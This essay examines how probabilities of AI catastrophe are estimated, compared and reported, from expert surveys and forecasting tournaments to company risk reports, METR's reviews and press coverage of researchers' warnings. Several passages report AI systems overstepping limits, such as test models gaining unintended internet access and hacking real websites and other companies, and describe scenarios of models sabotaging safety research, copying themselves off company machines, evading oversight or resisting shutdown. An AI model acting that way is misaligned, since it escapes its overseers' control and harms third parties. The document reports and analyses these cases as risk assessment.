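In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* described the result as a one-in-five chance that AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". That description left out the $100 billion threshold and the business-as-usual condition. An expert who expected a cyberattack costly enough to meet the threshold, but no deaths, would have contributed to the 21%, just as Sokolski's single letter contributed to the commission's 51%.

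The study's experts also estimated at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall probability from these figures, because the experts never estimated one and the catastrophes are probably correlated. For example, the same AI-designed virus could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If they overlapped completely, it would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

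The answer format may also have raised the estimates. Someone with no idea how bad a risk is might spread their probability evenly over the five severity levels, which puts 20% on "catastrophic". The experts did not simply do this, since their average severity for the worst risks was about 3.5 out of 5 and an even spread would give 3. But if they leaned even partly towards an even spread, they would have overestimated any level whose probability should have been only 1% or 2%. This might help explain why all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with precautions.

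Saeri and colleagues published their data and many of the experts' comments, so readers can see more than they can in the researcher survey. One expert, for example, argued that dangerous capabilities emerge as developers scale up AI systems, which makes them hard to predict and control. This is a reason to worry, but as with the WMD Commission's four factors, readers can't use it to decide whether the probability should be 21% rather than 5%.

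### A tournament in which hardly anyone changed their mind

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was designed to bring out people's reasons for their estimates. Its 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology or other relevant fields, and superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. They explained their estimates in writing, argued in teams, and could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results. "Catastrophe" here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

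| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' 3% is the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. They put the chance at 0.02% by 2030 and 1.1% by 2050, so quoting "3%" without the date could make the risk by 2030 seem 150 times greater than they thought it was.

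After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule, because people who share their evidence should move closer together. They think participants more likely looked for confirmation of what they already believed, especially on questions so distant that nobody would ever prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

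Some participants gave a simpler explanation in comments on the institute's announcement. They recalled hastily written notes, feedback that took more than a week to arrive, and large teams of mostly anonymous usernames. The tournament therefore shows that written arguments changed few minds in that setting, but it does not show that the arguments could not have changed more.

The experts were not a random sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that specialists willing to spend months on such a project were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. A different group of experts might well have given a median other than 3%.

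By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, but that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that, on average, superforecasters had given the AI advances that occurred a 9.7% probability, while experts had given them 24.6%.

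Those results favour the experts by a factor of about two and a half on this kind of question. They are a reason to put less trust in the superforecasters' 0.38% figure, particularly where a low forecast depended on slow AI progress. But a person can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill everyone. One commenter read the tournament report as showing that the two camps mostly disagreed about whether to reason from the details of AI or from how often predictions of doom have come true.

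### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the organisers asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" instead, after showing them examples such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

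| Extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

These are drops of nearly six orders of magnitude. No new evidence about AI or anything else had caused them.

The organisers switched from percentages to odds and added examples of rare events at the same time, so nobody knows which change mattered. The switch to odds may have mattered because people mostly see percentages between 5% and 95%, as in elections, and "0.0001%" is awkward to type, whereas they see odds like "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries. Alternatively, the examples may account for most of the effect, by suggesting that tiny numbers were normal. Commenters on the announcement proposed separating the two explanations by showing one group the lightning and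 president examples as percentages, and giving another group odds with only common events as examples.

The lower answer is not good evidence of the graduates' real opinion. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. That is roughly 650 times the graduates' figure for all causes combined, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The safest conclusion is that most of the graduates had no particular probability in mind and that their answers came from the form of the question.

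Being asked for odds may influence experts less. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among experts, who had mostly formed views beforehand, and among superforecasters, who are used to odds. Grace and colleagues make a similar argument about their own respondents but concede that the effect might apply to them somewhat. Even a much weaker effect would matter, because lowering the experts' 3% by a factor of only 100 would make the headline figure about 1 in 3,300.

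### The newest expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every few months. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel used the same definition of catastrophe as the tournament, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

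| Catastrophe caused by AI, median expert | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To turn these conditional forecasts into an overall probability, readers have to add their own estimate of how fast AI will progress, so two readers who accept all the panel's forecasts could still disagree about the risk. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored anything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at about 6%. Someone convinced that rapid progress is already under way would use the right-hand column.

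The institute also summarised the panel's reasons. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a larger one could kill 10% of humanity. Later events could help settle that disagreement, which makes the summary more useful than an average alone.

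The panel's report uses the WMD Commission's phrase "more likely than not" much more carefully. It says that experts think a "major AI-driven harm event", defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is more likely than not by 2050, and it gives the median probabilities (62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters). The same experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at between 1% and 5%, depending on the speed of progress. A headline that gave 62% as the chance of a catastrophe would overstate their estimate at least twelvefold, but a reader could quickly find the mistake by checking the report.

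The money threshold also matters, both here and in the Delphi study. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the panel's median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. AI-assisted crime could therefore cause nearly $100 billion in losses in a single year without killing anyone. That would be a serious harm, but not what most people picture when they read about an AI catastrophe.

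### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the best-known step-by-step estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered one route to disaster by 2070, in which AI systems that can plan and understand their situation gain power that nobody meant them to have. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have come true.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
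|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
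| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's result was therefore about 5%. All six inputs are subjective probabilities, as Bunn's were for nuclear terrorism, but readers can replace any of them. Someone who thinks safe systems are no harder to build than unsafe ones can put a low figure in the third row and get a much lower total. Grace and colleagues' survey is relevant to the fourth row. They asked how likely some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits, and taking actions to gain power was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than a 50% chance.

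In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new probabilities for the six steps, so readers can't tell which ones he revised. Doubling the third probability, from 40% to 80%, would raise the total above 10%, but so would smaller increases in several others.

Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points increases the total from 5% to 12%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 1.8%. Most people can't tell whether their own probability for "strong incentives" is 70% or 90%, so they can't use the calculation to tell a risk of 2% from one of 12%.

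Critics also object to multiplying the probabilities, which has the same weaknesses here as with Mueller's twenty obstacles to a nuclear plot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, calls the problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver named six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and got roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination, and each hurdle he cleared was a reason to raise his chances at the next. Likewise, if AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, humanity is probably worse at controlling them than Carlsmith's readers now assume. Carlsmith defined his later steps as conditional on the earlier ones, but it is hard to imagine six surprises in a row and adjust fully for each.

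Multiplying also leaves out every route to catastrophe that isn't on the list. Carlsmith's 5% excludes terrorists using AI to make a virus, so it can't serve as an estimate of AI catastrophe in general. Some pessimists, including Nate Soares, reverse the structure and argue that survival requires many things to go right. If humanity had to pass six tests, with an 80% chance of passing each, its chance of survival would be 26%. The arithmetic is sound in both directions. The disagreement is over whether disaster or safety would follow if nobody did anything special, and anyone who writes a list of steps tends to assume an answer before assigning any probabilities.

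### Asking the machines

On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first of Grace and colleagues' questions, word for word (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. In 88% of their answers, the models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

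The language models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had each studied the question separately, because the models learn from largely the same text, which probably includes the published surveys. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by the developers' training. A figure of 10% would fit that explanation, since it lies between the researchers' median and mean and at the bottom of the ranges that Hinton and Amodei made famous.

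Two results are harder to explain if models are only repeating published estimates. First, more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher probabilities. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheap end of the market to 13.2% at the expensive end. Second, models given more time to reason kept roughly the same best guess but raised the top of their range. But price is only a rough proxy for ability, and developers may also train expensive models differently. A fair test would be to train a model without the published estimates and see whether it still answered 10%.

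If journalists report a 10% risk estimate from an AI model, the figure will enter the training text of the next models and may influence the people who answer the next survey. This circularity could make the number more firmly established every year without anyone learning anything new about AI.

Systems built for forecasting deserve more attention because they have a track record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, including those in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that applies such systems to AI disasters. Its team includes Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his research on superforecasters. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5%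 by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

The track record may not carry over to these questions. AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the Astral Codex Ten article, and many of the most useful questions about AI risk are conditional. Nor can anyone check a forecast for 2050 yet. But the project also covers much smaller harms, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. Those may happen often enough to test whether the systems are well calibrated on AI harms, which can never be done for Hinton's 10%.

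### Comparing figures for the same event

The table lists the main figures and what each one refers to. The last column covers only what readers can inspect about how each number was produced.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability | Open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None | 10–25% | No reasoning for the figure |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) | Questions and answers |
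| Kauk | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 10% | Questions, answers and short explanations |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost, or similar | 2030 | 21.5% for the worst risk | Definitions, data and comments |
| Tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% and 3% | Written arguments |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | 2% or 10%, by speed of progress | Definitions and summarised reasons |
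| Carlsmith | Permanent disempowerment by power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% | Every step of the first figure |

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the estimates are for the same event and deadline. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2030, the 2026 panel's experts gave between 0.08% and 1%, and the AI forecasters gave less than 0.5%. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi panel's 21.5% doesn't contradict these estimates. It has the same deadline, but its threshold for catastrophe is about 800 times lower if one counts only deaths.

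Some disagreement remains even when people answer the same question. The tournament's experts and superforecasters both estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, and their medians differed by a factor of eight. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports the two groups' estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% and 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160. A clearer definition can't remove this difference, because the groups disagree about how the world works. Averaging their estimates would give about 10%, which neither group believes.

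## How do AI risk reports and their authors' public statements differ?

Formal reports on AI tend to describe the risk of catastrophe in words such as "low", while some people at the companies that write them give percentages in interviews and online posts. The words and percentages often refer to different things, so a large gap between them doesn't necessarily mean anyone is hiding their real opinion.

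*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, with the help of more than 100 experts. Governments that attended a summit at Bletchley in England commissioned the series, but the experts had full control over the content. The report covers loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. This might happen if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. According to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy, experts' views on how likely this is "vary widely". According to Axios, the report says today's systems are not capable of causing it.

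The phrase "vary widely" accurately describes the estimates in the previous section, where two groups answering the same question gave 0.12% and 20%. It also resembles what the IPCC's rules require when evidence is limited and experts disagree. But readers also need the range, because the phrase could describe answers from 1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 90%.

### What Anthropic means by "low"

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of its own models. The report's longest argument is about misalignment, which roughly means that a model works towards something its makers would object to. The company considered eight ways this could lead to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to computers outside the company. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, and cited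 recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported.

"Risk" here means expected harm, which is different from the probability of a catastrophe. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, sets out how Anthropic breaks it down. For each kind of misalignment,

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

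Anthropic then makes a claim in words about most of these terms.

| Kind of severe misalignment | Chance or expected harm | Will the harm be prevented? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, appearing only in certain contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, appearing in most contexts | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Deliberately engineered by someone | Risk is low | No separate claim |

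Much of the argument depends on the further claim that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly evading oversight. If they were good at it, the lack of alarming discoveries would be weak evidence of safety. Mowshowitz thinks this claim is probably true for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble. In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. These incidents weaken any argument that relies on Anthropic noticing problems, though they don't show that the models can hide what they do.

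Mowshowitz also doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, so he finds the final rating "kind of vibey". On the US intelligence scale, the "very unlikely" in the third row of the table would mean 5% to 20%, and the "likely" would mean 55% to 80%. If Anthropic used the words that way, 20% to 45% of the harm would go unprevented. Multiplying that range by the 5% to 20% gives 1% to 9%, which still has to be multiplied by the harm such a model would do. Few people would call a 9% chance of an unprevented catastrophe "very low". Anthropic probably means something much smaller by "very unlikely", but a reader can't tell from the words whether it means one in 100 or one in a million.

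Publishing the argument let readers find a problem with it. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But Anthropic rated one component, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". Mowshowitz points out that the overall risk therefore had to be at least "low" anyway, since a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

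Anthropic said it raised the rating because of uncertainty. Its *System Card* (2026) for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, repeats on 1 September that "low" reflects "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. Intelligence analysts have to report likelihood and confidence separately, but Anthropic's rating combines them in a single word. Greater uncertainty can still justify a higher rating. For example, someone who was sure the risk was 0.1%, and now sees a 10% chance that it is really 5%, should raise their overall estimate to about 0.6%. But readers can't tell from "low" whether Anthropic's best guess has changed or whether Anthropic is only less confident in the old one.

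In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another system card, changing its description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, the risk report changed "very low" to "low". The first change fixed a mistake and the second reflected a reassessment, but nobody could have judged from the words alone how much either change mattered.

Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low". This is the risk that AI speeds up AI development so much that society can't keep up or loses control. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and the investor site Webull both noted that the company was less confident than before because its best tests had "saturated", meaning that models already score so well on them that the tests can't show further improvement.

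OpenAI also used the word "low" in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, which rated risk as low, medium, high or critical. The April 2025 version dropped the two lower levels and classifies models by whether they have reached a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. These levels describe what a model could help someone do and give no probability that anyone will do it. OpenAI's leaders have used stronger language in public. In early September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time "calls for extreme caution" and that it was becoming harder to know how capable AI is, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Neither remark gives a probability, so readers could not compare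 either one with a rating even if the rating were defined.

### Evidence that only a reviewer can see

An AI company has better reasons than most authors to withhold evidence. In its April 2026 report on the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said it had removed text that might help people misuse AI or that would reveal trade secrets. The usual remedy is to let an independent reviewer read the full version. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has read the full versions of Anthropic's reports several times.

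In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users, and found the evidence "generally clearly represented". In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's February report on automated research. METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how staff used the model had a small sample and badly framed questions. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

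METR's largest assessment appeared on 5 November, after its staff had spent 11 weeks interviewing employees and studying internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, which was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI, but it was very unsure of that number.

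These estimates of speed do not translate into any particular chance of catastrophe, but they do bear on Anthropic's ratings. The company's safety policy treats it as an early warning sign if automated research doubles the pace of progress, and in August Anthropic did not think its research was moving that fast. METR compared the public and private versions of the August report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

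Readers can check only some of the evidence behind the assessment. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment, includes METR's statement on redactions. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it printed a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

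The unredacted material includes an index of test scores, on which progress since October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models. The unredacted material also includes informal polls in which employees said that AI made them up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person working faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

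A reviewer in this position can confirm that the hidden evidence exists and that the public description of it is fair, and can give its own conclusions. It can't easily confirm that the company showed it everything relevant. METR also couldn't promise that another competent reviewer would agree with it, because it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR had 11 weeks of access, and its understanding of what might slow progress down changed several times as it received more detail, so outsiders should hold their own opinions on the subject tentatively.

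Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a company's "low" rating is justified. Suppose also that a careful reviewer would endorse 90% of justified ratings but also 30% of unjustified ones, because the evidence is ambiguous. An endorsement should then raise your estimate to 75%, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If you had seen the evidence yourself, you might have settled on 95% or 10%. An endorsement from a reviewer that hardly ever criticised anyone should change your estimate much less, so METR's harsh verdict in May makes its favourable ones more informative. METR accepts no payment for its reviews, but it depends on AI companies for access.

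Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" and so increase the risk METR worries about. That is a good reason to hide research methods but a much weaker one to leave "low" undefined, because no competitor could build a better model from learning that Anthropic means less than 1%.

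Governments have the same problem with classified intelligence. In October 2002, US agencies gave Congress a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and published a shorter version. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had access to both, found in 2004 that the public version had dropped many of the caveats, making the judgments sound more certain than they were. METR made the same comparison for the August report in under three months and found an error that made the report more reassuring than it should have been.

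Officials who receive a classified estimate can ask for the underlying evidence and act on it. But most information about AI risk comes from the companies, and an outside reviewer sees only what a company agrees to show. Governments also eventually declassify old estimates. An AI company could likewise commit to releasing what it withheld, since a research method is no longer worth hiding once every competitor has discovered it.

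### Two posts in September

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a post announcing his resignation, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and "gambling with our lives". The post had over 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

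Coxon's sentence describes what other people believe and gives no probability. The word "could" applies to anything with a chance above zero. The sentence's deadline is about four years away.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied within hours (on Tuesday night according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), or Wednesday 9 September according to CBS News, reporting from London). He agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." This is his own estimate, and it covers the period to September 2036. He set no upper limit, so his figure could be 11% or 60%.

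A third researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Coxon had similarly claimed that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit to fear in private. If that is true, official statements understate how worried their authors are. Two colleagues have backed up parts of Coxon's account, which is some evidence for it, but people who disagreed had less reason to post.

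Hubinger also mentioned the risk report. "I think the risk from present models is low," he wrote, adding that he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His number and the report therefore cover different risks.

| | August risk report, on misalignment | Hubinger's post |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Models that existed by 15 July 2026 | Future superintelligence |
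| Outcome | Catastrophic harm | Death of all humans |
| Quantity | Expected harm | Probability within ten years |
| Answer | "Low" | More than 10% |
| Who believes it | The company | One employee |
| Shown analysis | Eight claims with arguments, partly redacted | None |

The report and the public statement are consistent, just as a doctor can find nothing wrong with a patient's heart today and still put the chance of a heart attack within ten years at more than 10%. Anthropic had encountered the same distinction between present and future risk in April, when it revised its report on Mythos Preview. The revised text expresses optimism only about "the alignment failure modes we have identified" in that model, which leaves open whether the company can fix failures in later ones.

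The bottom row of the table is more troubling because Anthropic's detailed argument concerns the danger its researchers worry about less, while the one they worry about more has a number with no analysis. The risk report does discuss automated research, which is close to Hubinger's subject. It describes a possible year in which AI research advances as if its resources had grown between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold. Mowshowitz quotes the company as writing that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" of serious harm. Anthropic calls the effects "at least plausible" if AI can do nearly all research and development.

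That is close to Sherman Kent's rule for events whose odds nobody can honestly give, but a lack of consensus doesn't justify publishing nothing. Anthropic could ask its researchers for anonymous estimates of the probability of a defined event by a fixed date, then publish the full distribution with their reasons. Readers would learn whether 10% is typical and whether senior staff really are more worried. The survey would still measure researchers' beliefs rather than the risk itself, and it would need more care than the surveys METR criticised.

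Some people doubt that such warnings are sincere. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that for some people alarming forecasts might be partly a marketing strategy. Coxon denied this in advance, writing "This is not a marketing stunt". He also left a company that was about to sell shares to the public, which would be an expensive way to advertise it. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence seems unlikely to attract investors. Both men probably meant what they wrote, as Allison did when he wrote about nuclear terrorism, but a sincere warning can still be inaccurate.

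### What the press did with the numbers

Several outlets reported the posts accurately. Axios, in its article on the extinction debate, attributed the 10% to Hubinger and included his deadline. Open, in *‘AI could kill us all’*, warned readers that the number was a personal estimate and that Coxon was concerned about future systems, not today's chatbots. Others were less careful, including PBS, Williamson (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, and the writer Cal Newport in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The table compares their versions with the two posts.

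| Who | What they wrote | Difference from the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI developers believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Original |
| Hubinger | More than 10% within the next decade | Original |
| The Irish Times | A "whistleblower" forecast a more than 10% chance by the 2030 World Cup | Joins Hubinger's number to Coxon's deadline, and seems to credit Coxon |
| Axios, on the insiders | Three researchers warned that AI could destroy humans this decade | Gives Hubinger Coxon's deadline |
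| Axios, on how AI could kill us | Researchers acknowledged a "non-zero chance" in the next decade | Replaces 10% with anything above zero |
| Williamson | AI could kill us all "within a decade" | Puts Hubinger's deadline in a quotation from Coxon |
| PBS | Some developers believe AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade | Weakens "kill us all" |
| Newport | Anthropic threatened to kill billions of people | Turns a warning into a threat |

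The Irish Times made the most consequential mistake, reporting Hubinger's 10% chance over ten years as a 10% chance by June 2030. If the risk were spread evenly, his figure would imply about 1% a year, or about 4% by June 2030, which is less than half the newspaper's figure. At a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance by June 2030 would mean about 25% over ten years. But the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, because it comes from systems that don't exist yet. Hubinger might put most of it after 2030, or most of it before then if he expects superintelligence soon. His post doesn't give enough information to convert his figure to one for 2030.

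The column ends by putting the odds of humans still existing in 2030 at "almost 90 per cent". On the even-spread assumption, Hubinger's minimum figure would make it 96%. The column is partly a joke, and Véliz argues in it that such predictions "are not saying much about the world". But neither man made the 90 per cent forecast, which may be the only number some readers remember.

The two phrases are easy to confuse. In September 2026, "by the end of the decade" meant within about four years, while "within the next decade" meant within ten. Some readers may take "the next decade" to mean the 2030s. Hubinger could have prevented most of the confusion by writing "by 2036".

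Even careful news reports used "could" ambiguously. CBS News wrote that Hubinger saw a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans". Taken literally, that is the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it does. If AI had a 50% chance of becoming able to kill everyone, and a 20% chance of doing it once able, the chance that it could would be 50% and the chance that it does would be 10%. Hubinger's own post leaves some room for both readings, but Axios took him to mean the chance of extinction, which is the more natural reading.

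Errors by the Irish Times and Newport made the warning more frightening, while those in PBS, Williamson and the "non-zero" version made it milder. That differs from the Lugar survey of 2005, which later writers mostly exaggerated, but eight headlines and articles are too few to establish a pattern. Omission may be a more common fault. CBS News quoted Hubinger's number but not his statement that the risk from present models is low, so its readers could easily have concluded that the danger came from the chatbot on their phone.

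### What polls could show

A pollster who asked the same question before and after 8 September could measure whether public concern about AI had changed, but would struggle to link any change to Hubinger's number. A poll from late September would also capture the effects of several other events. In July, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and more than 1,300 AI company employees signed a letter asking the US government to support efforts to control the pace of AI development. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged hacks by their own systems. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down.

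Small changes would also be hard to detect. If each poll questioned 1,000 randomly chosen people and about half of them were worried, a shift of up to 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Changing the wording from "concerned about AI" to "concerned that AI could threaten human survival" between the two polls could move the result by more than that.

Pollsters mostly ask how worried people are about AI or whether development is too fast. Someone can be very worried about a 1% chance of extinction, so a rise in worry wouldn't show that people believed the 10%, or had heard of it. A pollster would have to ask how likely they think extinction is by a particular year, and the experiment with college graduates in the previous section suggests that the answers would depend heavily on the format. To isolate the effect of the number, researchers could randomly assign people to read Hubinger's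 full post, the same post without the 10%, or The Irish Times's version, and then ask each group to estimate the probability of extinction by 2030 and by 2036.

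## Should AI catastrophe probabilities inform policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should give no weight to probability estimates of AI catastrophe, such as an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the chance of human extinction is above 10%. They gave their reasons in the 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they reissued in October 2026, when such figures were widely reported. They do not object to the forecasts as academic work or as a guide for companies, and they accept that a 10% risk over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society. But they argue that no one can justify such a figure well enough for a government to rely on it.

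### No cases, no theory, no reasons to give

The argument starts with the three things a probability can be based on: counts of past cases, a model, or judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI catastrophe has no useful reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these is a basis for estimating how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

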